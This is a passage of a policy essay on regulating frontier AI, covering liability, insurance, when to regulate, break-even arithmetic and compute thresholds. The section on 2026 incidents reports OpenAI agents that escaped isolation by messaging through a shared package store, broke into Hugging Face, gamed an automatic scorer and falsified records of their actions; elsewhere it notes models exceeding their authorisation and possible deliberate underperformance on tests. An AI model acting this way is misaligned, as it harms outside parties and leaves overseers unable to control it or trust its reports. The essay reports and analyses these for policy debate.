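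Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy as a classical liberal, values Anthropic at $800 billion in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, his 2026 statement of his political views. Trout had put the figure at about $60 billion in 2025. A developer worth $800 billion would pay for the $2 billion precaution. But Ball also imagines a criminal using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, of which the company could cover at most 16%. As AI companies grow, the judgment-proof argument therefore becomes weaker for any fixed amount of harm, but not if the potential harm grows as quickly.

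Trout thinks people make too much of judgment-proofness. The simple model assumes that a company cares only about its present assets, and it leaves out future profits, the privileges a bankrupt company loses and everything its managers value besides money. He thinks that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He is probably right, but he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and the harm in the example is $2 trillion, 100 times as large. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment, but that doesn't show how they would behave if they faced one for $2 trillion. Trout also doesn't conclude that developers take enough care. He thinks that competition between them distorts their decisions at least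 as much as judgment-proofness does.

Liability can also be too strong. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a study of AI legal advice, warns that relying on liability alone may make companies excessively cautious when a technology is new and its risks are uncertain. It also describes companies that use their terms of service to limit what users can claim. Such terms bind customers, who have agreed to them. But an outsider whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no contract with the developer, so liability law is the only one of these market remedies they can use.

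That makes it important to keep the law in place. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, reminded the Senate of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI. Free-market writers also disagree about how much courts should do. Thierer names product defect law among the remedies that make new AI rules unnecessary, while Ball despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms. Opponents of chip controls who rely on the courts should be willing to let them hear product defect cases over AI.

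The market failure is different for export controls. A chipmaker keeps the profit from selling to a Chinese buyer, while the public bears any military consequences. A court could not calculate damages for a small shift in the balance of power, and there would be no individual victim to sue. Liability is therefore not a realistic substitute for export controls.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help by adding money for victims and giving insurers a reason to watch the developer. An insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect their work, refuse them cover or pay for safety research. But insurance also gives the policyholder less reason to take care, since someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Whether it reduces accidents overall depends on which effect is larger. Trout gives examples of insurers that enforced safety codes and spread good practice, and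 of others that priced risks too low to win business or encouraged their customers to tick boxes and hide information.

AI developers' insurance may cover them if a model gives a client wrong information, or injures someone as part of a physical product. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, although more insurers are writing AI exclusions into their contracts. Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for claims arising from the same error. If the limit is $5 million, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for 50 lawsuits over the same data breach.

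Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of property and casualty cover in total, which is 1% of the $2 trillion harm in the example. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so they could not pay for a catastrophe of that size even if they spent the whole surplus.

Trout does not think the market will solve this by itself. He wants the law to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer they jointly own. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he borrowed the liability rules of the nuclear power industry. Victims would not need to prove that the developer was at fault, only the developer would be liable,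 and its liability would be capped. He would set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets and require insurance. Insuring a company worth $100 billion in this way would take far more cover than anyone now sells.

Nuclear power is an awkward precedent for both sides. Trout sees it as a model for making a dangerous industry insurable, while Cochrane cites it as an industry that vague fears shut down for a generation.

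Compulsory insurance would be a form of regulation, and it would require a developer to disclose its plans, because an insurer can't price the risk of a training run it knows nothing about. A critic of government power may still prefer it to a reporting rule, because the developer would disclose those plans to an insurer instead of a federal agency.

### Compensation before the catastrophe

Ordinary insurance makes no sense for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. A proposal called apocalypse insurance tries to solve this from libertarian premises. It starts from the familiar rule that one person's freedom doesn't include harming others. A libertarian can support free markets and still object to being hit or exposed to lead dust, and can expect the polluter to pay for the damage.

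People who might cause more damage than they could pay for can pool their money. If 100 people each have a 1% risk of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, on average one of them will do so, and each contributes a tenth of their wealth to cover the damage. Somebody who takes such risks without cover keeps any gains and leaves the losses to others. The proposal treats this as a kind of theft, and limited liability as a subsidy for taking risks.

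Payment for a risk of extinction must come before the risk is imposed. A developer would pay everyone it endangers for permission, and anyone who thought the payment sufficient would be better off accepting it. People already tolerate a small risk from aircraft flying over their homes. If the risk from AI is large, the price would be too, and developers might find it cheaper to stop or to make their systems safer. The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks restraining AI developers must contradict libertarian principles. As a policy it has immediate problems, and its author doesn't expect governments to adopt it. He wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development instead.

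The first difficulty is setting the price, because experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction and there are no past cases to calculate it from. The proposal suggests using large prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But nobody who correctly bets on extinction can collect the winnings, so the market would tend to underprice the risk.

Consent is also a problem because, under a strict reading of property rights, one person who refuses every offer can stop the project for everyone else. If an official sets a fair price on that person's behalf, the payment is a tax.

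The money would have to reach everyone in the world, because everyone is at risk. If each person accepted $100 a year, the total for 8 billion people would be $800 billion a year, as much as Ball's figure for the entire value of Anthropic. Some authority would have to assess the risk, bill developers in several countries and send money to people who may have no bank account. That authority would need much more power than an office that collects quarterly reports.

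Commercial insurers may all refuse to offer cover. A law that forbids training without insurance would then amount to a ban, even if legislators meant to leave the decision to the market. The government could avoid this by selling the cover itself, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes. Governments already support insurance against terrorism and nuclear accidents. Developers would pay premiums based on their risk, and officials could spend the money on safety work. Because the state couldn't pay out after human extinction either, the premium would work as a tax on risk. To set it, officials would have to estimate the risk of a particular company's model, which again raises Cochrane's question about what officials can know.

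Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed that courts manage the risk by penalizing developers after smaller accidents. If a developer's system caused modest harm but could have caused far more, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the accident resembled. The developer would then pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or destroy the courts. But *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Suitable accidents may also be hard to find, and developers may not learn much from occasional, unpredictable awards.

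### Two sceptics of regulation who accept some oversight

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks most proposed AI regulation is premature or badly designed. In his ninety-five theses on AI, from 2024, he argues that a comprehensive law would lock in definitions while the technology was still changing. He would remove rules across most of the economy so that companies and governments could adapt. But he supports mandatory safety tests and disclosures for the few developers that do the largest training runs.

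Hammond argues that narrow rules for a technology can affect fewer people than broad rules for its uses. A law about risky uses of AI may apply to every hospital, bank and employer, he says, citing the EU AI Act, while a compute threshold applies to only a handful of large developers. He considers compute an imperfect but simple measure of a model's capability, and recommends using it temporarily. He also thinks a reporting requirement would not keep newcomers out, since a company that can spend $100 million on a training run can afford to report it.

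Hammond doesn't estimate the cost of reporting, but the claim is plausible for the paperwork alone. At the rental price given earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $520 million, so a compliance bill of $5 million would add about 1%. His argument supports disclosure by frontier developers, but not a duty on every owner of AI chips. His insistence that the threshold be temporary is a reason to give a disclosure law an expiry date.

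Ball is more suspicious of the state. He is sceptical that AI itself will try to destroy humanity, and he opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. His one exception is for catastrophic misuse by people, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants or, soon, the development of biological weapons. He accepts the judgment-proof argument and regards protection from such attacks as part of national defence, which is a basic reason for having a state.

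Most importantly, Ball expects national-security agencies to try to take control of frontier models and keep them from the public once the models can serve as weapons. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will only delay this a little. He wants them instead to define a limited role for the state now, and he wants private institutions to stand between the state and the developers.

The two men would therefore judge a chip control differently, though neither's argument would justify a remote off-switch. Hammond accepts direct disclosure to the government and defended the use of the Defense Production Act to require it. Ball would ask whether an independent body could receive the information first. He could object to a reporting rule that sends everything to BIS, an agency with security duties, even if the rule's threshold is high.

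Ball's forecast also has a weakness, because a government that wants control may start with a modest law, and a private intermediary may lack the power to resist. His proposal protects against state control only if the intermediary has some legal independence and the law limits what it must hand over.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

If AI companies reliably stop when their own tests reveal a danger, the government has less reason to build the means of stopping them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for years a leading example of a promise to stop, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

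The change fits the competitive pressure that Trout describes. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, who may build the same dangerous system a few months later. Supporters of regulation can fairly infer that voluntary pledges are least dependable in a close race. Anthropic may still care about safety, because a company may reasonably decide that pausing alone would make nobody safer.

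OpenAI did stop some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a broader pause in September, covering other training and testing in which OpenAI's most capable models used outside tools. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

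OpenAI's response is the best evidence of 2026 for the free-market side. The company gave up training time and a product launch without a licensing office ordering it to, and it had a commercial reason, since few businesses would buy a model that might attack outsiders. But the August pause came after the harm, and OpenAI decided for itself what to suspend and when it would be safe to resume. One company's response to its own accidents is also weak evidence of what a less cautious competitor would do, or of what OpenAI would do if stopping threatened its survival.

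On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

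A common standard could reduce the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, because each company would know that its main rivals had made the same promise. Free-market critics can cite the accord as proof that the industry can agree on safeguards without a statute. Supporters of early action can reply that a signatory may leave when keeping the promise becomes expensive, and that companies outside the accord have promised nothing. A legal duty to report large training runs would let the government check for itself whether a company had paused as promised, even if the law gave it no power to order a pause.

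## Decide whether to act now or wait

If markets leave a danger unmanaged, a government still has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston explained why that decision is hard. While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but cannot predict its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

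Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI chips. A location check built into the hardware can cover only chips made after the rule takes effect, so each year of delay leaves more unchecked chips in data centres. But an official who wrote a compute threshold in 2023 had to guess which models would be dangerous in 2026.

### The case for waiting

Thierer (2024), in *Thierer Testimony for the JEC Hearing on AI and Economic Growth*, recommended that Congress delay burdensome new AI regulations through a "learning period moratorium", and he gave more detail in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). Congress would block certain new AI rules at the federal, state and local levels for a limited time, while existing laws would still cover any harm AI caused. Thierer expects small companies and open-source developers to use the time to grow, and policymakers to use it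 to learn which problems need new rules.

At a minimum, he wants the moratorium to stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He also advises lawmakers to regulate what AI systems do rather than their inputs. Chips are an input, so domestic chip controls would conflict with his principles even after the moratorium ended.

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have bound only the states. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), it would have stopped them for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models or automated decision systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The ten-year version would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53 but would not have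 changed any federal chip control.

Critics of early rules fear that lawmakers will write wrong guesses into law. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that the best policy comes from experience and that hasty regulation cuts that learning short. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) calls for governments to prepare for regulation, but it also gives good examples of this problem. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

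Critics also expect a mistaken rule to last. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it may take years to correct a bad statute. AI rules have been easier to remove so far. Trump revoked the federal reporting order after 15 months, and BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI Act and then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But few businesses or officials depended on any of these rules, so their removal is weak evidence that a government could easily abolish a chip register after ten years of use.

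A ban on regulation can also last longer than planned, as Thierer's own precedents show. Congress made the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that restrains federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight doesn't expire until 2028.

Early rules may also sacrifice benefits that nobody can foresee. Winter and Bullock think that without regulatory barriers, cheap nuclear power would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute writes that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw how large online commerce would become. He adds that a government that turns to heavier rules after every advance in AI doesn't have much of a policy. This is a good objection to rules that officials improvise in alarm, but it largely doesn't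 apply to a law that specifies in advance what will trigger it.

### The case for acting early

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. Some free-market writers answer that developers can release weaker systems first and learn from small failures. Reason magazine quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who hoped this approach would minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". It can work if systems improve slowly enough for people to respond to each failure before the next. If they improve faster, the first serious failure may be irreversible.

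Governments also need years to prepare to respond. They have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft flexible legal powers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, and it expects voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness. These AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock think even the British institute's funding is far too low.

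Even the mildest chip control needs qualified staff. BIS can write a reporting rule in months, but the reports will be of little use until the agency employs people who can tell an alarming answer from a routine one.

The American government acted quickly in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Opponents of new controls can reasonably say that existing powers were enough, but withdrawing a model for weeks is crude and fits Winter and Bullock's prediction that an unprepared government will regulate harshly and badly.

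### A break-even calculation

The two sides disagree about how to weigh a small chance of enormous harm against a more certain cost. A simple calculation helps show where they differ. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

Suppose that delaying a control for a year carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $50 trillion of harm, and that the control would have a 20% chance of preventing it. Acting now is then worth 0.001 × 0.2 × $50 trillion = $10 billion, so the control is worth imposing now if it costs less than $10 billion a year. The digital economy contributed $2.6 trillion to American GDP in 2022, so a control that reduced that contribution by more than about 0.4% would cost too much.

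| What changes | Chance of catastrophe in the year | Harm | How often the control averts it | Value of acting a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | $50 trillion | 1 in 5 | $10 billion |
| Higher chance | 1% | $50 trillion | 1 in 5 | $100 billion |
| Lower chance | 0.01% | $50 trillion | 1 in 5 | $1 billion |
| Less harm | 0.1% | $5 trillion | 1 in 5 | $1 billion |
| Less effective control | 0.1% | $50 trillion | 1 in 100 | $500 million |
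| All three lower | 0.01% | $5 trillion | 1 in 100 | $5 million |

Someone who accepts all three lower figures should pay no more than $5 million a year. That might cover quarterly reports from a few companies, but it would not cover a cap on compute.

The control could also increase the risk. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would reduce the overall risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. A control that moved development to a less careful country would do harm even if it cost nothing.

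Winter and Bullock use similar arithmetic to defend almost unlimited public spending on preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% justifies the cost a thousand times over. This argument is too generous, because it would justify almost any scheme with a small chance of helping. In the starting case, if the control has only a 5% chance of working as described, its value falls from $10 billion to $500 million.

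Critics would add a term for the risk that a control outlives its purpose. Let *B* be the control's yearly value while it is useful, *T* the number of useful years, *L* the number of useless years that might follow, and *q* the chance that they do. The total benefit is *B* × *T*, and the government should expect to pay for *T* + *qL* years. The highest yearly cost worth paying is therefore *B* × *T* ÷ (*T* + *qL*).

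If *B* is $10 billion and the control is useful for five years, with an even chance of lingering for another 20 useless ones, the limit falls to $3.3 billion. If the control is certain to linger, the limit is $2 billion. An expiry clause that cut the chance of lingering to 10% would raise the limit to $7.1 billion. Giving less weight to costs far in the future would raise all these limits somewhat. Waiting for better evidence is valuable to the extent that it lowers *q*, which it can do because a government that understands the problem is less likely to make a lasting mistake.

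### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course that they call radical optionality. The government would avoid restrictive rules for now but do everything it could to become capable of regulating well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- Nobody knows what risks and benefits such systems would bring.
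- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

They do not defend the first assumption, and anyone who rejects it has much less reason to accept the plan.

Their list of measures includes reporting duties, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government tests of models, better security for model weights and more technical staff. They would let agencies update legal definitions without a new statute. They also like rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

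Reports on large training runs fit the plan best. Winter and Bullock endorse them and describe BIS's 2024 proposal as roughly five companies each sending an email every few months. That description leaves out BIS's follow-up questions, but the proposal would have left companies free to train. A confidential register of the largest clusters would fit for the same reason. Research into location verification would also fit, because it would let a government test the method before deciding whether to require it.

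Export bans and caps on compute do not fit, because they restrict sales or development as soon as they take effect. A cap that took effect only after a specified event would come closer. Remote halting would give a government one more option in an emergency, but Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because they worry that a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents.

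A critic would answer that officials who have the means to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock admit the danger and rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies. But supervision by the White House doesn't protect against abuses by the White House itself, and they think the government appears to have abused wartime and national-security powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. People who expect a catastrophe soon would object instead that this approach is too slow, because staff hired over several years can't help with a danger that arrives in six months.

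Thierer accepts part of this programme. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), given after the moratorium failed, he said that CAISI should oversee the safety of frontier models and that Congress could give it more authority and money. He would also consider light federal rules, such as transparency requirements. He still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, whereas Winter and Bullock think Congress should not do so until it has settled on a federal approach.

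The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is close to the middle course. It would require transparency and incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Large developers would also have to register and be independently audited every year. Unlike Winter and Bullock's plan, the bill includes an emergency power. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

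Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to any federal law that blocks state rules for three years. Keith (2026) quotes him in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That is a fair argument against a moratorium, but it is equally an argument against a threshold that Congress writes into a statute and leaves unchanged for three years.

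### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and they published their findings in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best evidence of what happened.

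OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

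The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the codes that would earn a pass. They continued because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

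The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and that they were not confident they would have noticed it lying. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote separately that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and that she was not sure there would be another warning in time. Her percentage is a personal impression on an undefined scale, so it cannot go into the break-even calculation.

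In August, the legal think tank LawAI noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the preceding weeks. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two more cases, involving RubyGems in May and an Australian government health portal in June, came to light later. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that such incidents could go unreported even under European law unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose.

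State lawmakers called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Many people in the industry were worried too. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,200.

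The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. Their request is therefore closer to radical optionality than to a cap. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because a laboratory that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

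### How much the incidents tell us about timing

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that time is short. OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking, and the break-in is better evidence of poor supervision than of rapid progress. The letter shows that many insiders are worried about automated AI research, but it doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

AI systems reportedly write most of the code at some frontier companies, which Winter and Bullock see as an early form of self-improvement. Faster coding may not speed up research much overall, because researchers also have to choose good questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Showing a sustained acceleration would require evidence that progress kept speeding up as AI did more of the work.

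Published forecasts of when AI will match people at most work range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. Cotra expects extremely rapid advances within six months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the American government will take over the most advanced AI work, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock are less certain than Aschenbrenner, and they accept that most of their plan would be redundant if progress stalled.

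Cautious forecasts can be badly wrong. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade because it kept expecting growth to level off. But one example chosen in hindsight doesn't show that AI will follow the same path, and a trend can slow when money, electricity or good ideas run short.

This disagreement matters less for cheap controls than for expensive ones. A person who expects slow progress might put the chance of catastrophe in the coming year at 0.01% instead of 0.1%. If the other starting figures stay the same, acting now would still be worth $1 billion, which is far more than a reporting duty on a few companies should cost. The same person would have good reason to reject a cap that cost $5 billion a year, while someone who accepted the 0.1% figure might support it.

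### Would chip controls have prevented the attack?

The federal chip controls now in force or before Congress probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Export licences and checks on foreign customers would have been irrelevant, because OpenAI is an American company and was testing its own agents. A location check would have shown that the chips were where they belonged. The weakness was in software that let the agents pass messages to one another.

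The reports BIS proposed in 2024 would probably not have revealed the flaw either, because OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated and would presumably have described them that way. An inspector might have found the flaw through a cybersecurity audit of the software, but not by counting chips.

A remote off-switch could have stopped the agents once somebody noticed them, but OpenAI could already shut down its own tests. A low enough cap on compute might have prevented OpenAI from training the models, but it would also have stopped every other developer from training models of that size, a far greater burden than securing the test.

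The incidents are a reason to raise the probability of harm in the break-even calculation, but also to lower the share of that harm a chip control would avert, at least when the danger comes from a known American developer using its own systems. They are a better argument for mandatory incident reports and the independent investigations METR wants. A compute threshold could determine which developers these measures apply to, but neither measure requires a limit on chips.

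Chip controls are more relevant to the request in "Pacing the Frontier". If several governments agreed to slow AI development, each would want evidence that the others' developers had slowed down. Large clusters are among the few things an outsider can count. A government that may want such an agreement has good reason to start building a register of chips now, even if it doesn't plan to limit how they are used.

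## Check whether compute picks out the dangerous systems

A law that requires reports or audits from AI developers has to specify which developers it covers, and most such laws use a compute threshold to do this. The threshold should select only the few models that most deserve attention. If it is badly chosen, it burdens harmless businesses, misses dangerous systems, or does both.

### What a threshold is for

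In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make a detailed case for using a compute threshold, but only as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and the developers of those models would have to test them carefully. The test results would then determine which precautions a developer must take. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though a platform doesn't suddenly become harmful at that size.

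More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. Each of these links is only a correlation, so Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

They prefer compute to better proxies for practical reasons. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, but can test a model's capabilities only during or after training. A cloud provider can check the total without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute is also hard to fake, because a developer that uses less of it will usually get a worse model. A developer could, however, deliberately make its model underperform on a capability test.

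A threshold also exempts anyone who can't afford a large run, which includes most start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million, using a rental price they call optimistic. At the higher price given earlier, it would cost about $520 million.

They think the threshold should be higher when the duties are stricter, which is a sensible rule for judging a proposal. If a harmless model crosses a threshold that triggers a quarterly report, its developer wastes some staff time, but if the same threshold is a cap on training, the developer can't train the model.

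### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in the question. In its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere asked for thresholds that change over time.

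Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, a model from her own lab with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data and training methods made up for their smaller size. But Heim and Koessler claim only that more compute helps when the methods stay the same, and a comparison between models of different generations doesn't refute that. Parameter counts are also an imperfect guide to compute, since a developer can use a lot of compute to train a small model on more data.

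Her other main objection is harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. For example, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models, and one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without seeming much more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of its training data. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology, where specialised tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do and data quality matters more.

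They replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the limited purpose of a threshold. That is a fair defence of a threshold that only triggers a report, but not of a cap, because under a cap the amount of compute alone determines what a developer may train.

At the frontier, compute still tracks capability fairly well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, argued that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, fits this pattern. Compute is still a decent way to find the most capable new models, but a much worse way to find every model that could do serious harm.

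### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ FLOP *t* years later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
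| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the threefold rate, a developer could reach the same capability after three years without crossing even the European threshold, and renting the chips would cost about $19 million instead of $520 million. At the sixfold rate, it could do so in 39 days with about 460 H100s, fewer than the roughly 750 that trigger BIS's November rule on remote access.

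The true rate is very uncertain. CNAS (2024) projected that better algorithms and hardware together would cut the cost of training a model to a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost about fivefold over those five years. Algorithms would then have to supply the remaining 190-fold or so, about 2.9-fold a year. This supports the threefold row, but only as an inference from one projection.

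There are few studies of algorithmic progress, and researchers disagree about which kind of performance to measure. A method that barely improves a model's prediction of ordinary text may greatly improve its coding. Whether the compute required falls twofold or sixfold a year makes a 27-fold difference after three years, so no one knows where a threshold should be in 2029.

The largest training runs keep growing. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 81 such models by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵ FLOP. The range for the lower threshold is 103 to 306, so even the number of regulated models is hard to predict. By December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's a month, all of them above the European threshold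 of 10²⁵ FLOP (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

A fixed threshold thus covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time, and it misses new models that can do what only the largest could do when the law was written. The right correction depends on what the government fears. If it fears capabilities nobody has seen before, it should raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier. If it fears a known capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, though perhaps not as fast as efficiency improves, because defences can improve too. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, so if a proposal doesn't state its purpose, later officials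 can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

One solution is a threshold that moves automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that run were Grok 4's. Hooker prefers a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures in an index of risk. Legislators would no longer have to predict how much compute frontier models will use. But a developer's duties could lapse because a competitor had trained a larger model, even if the developer's own model could still help design a pathogen.

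### What training compute leaves out

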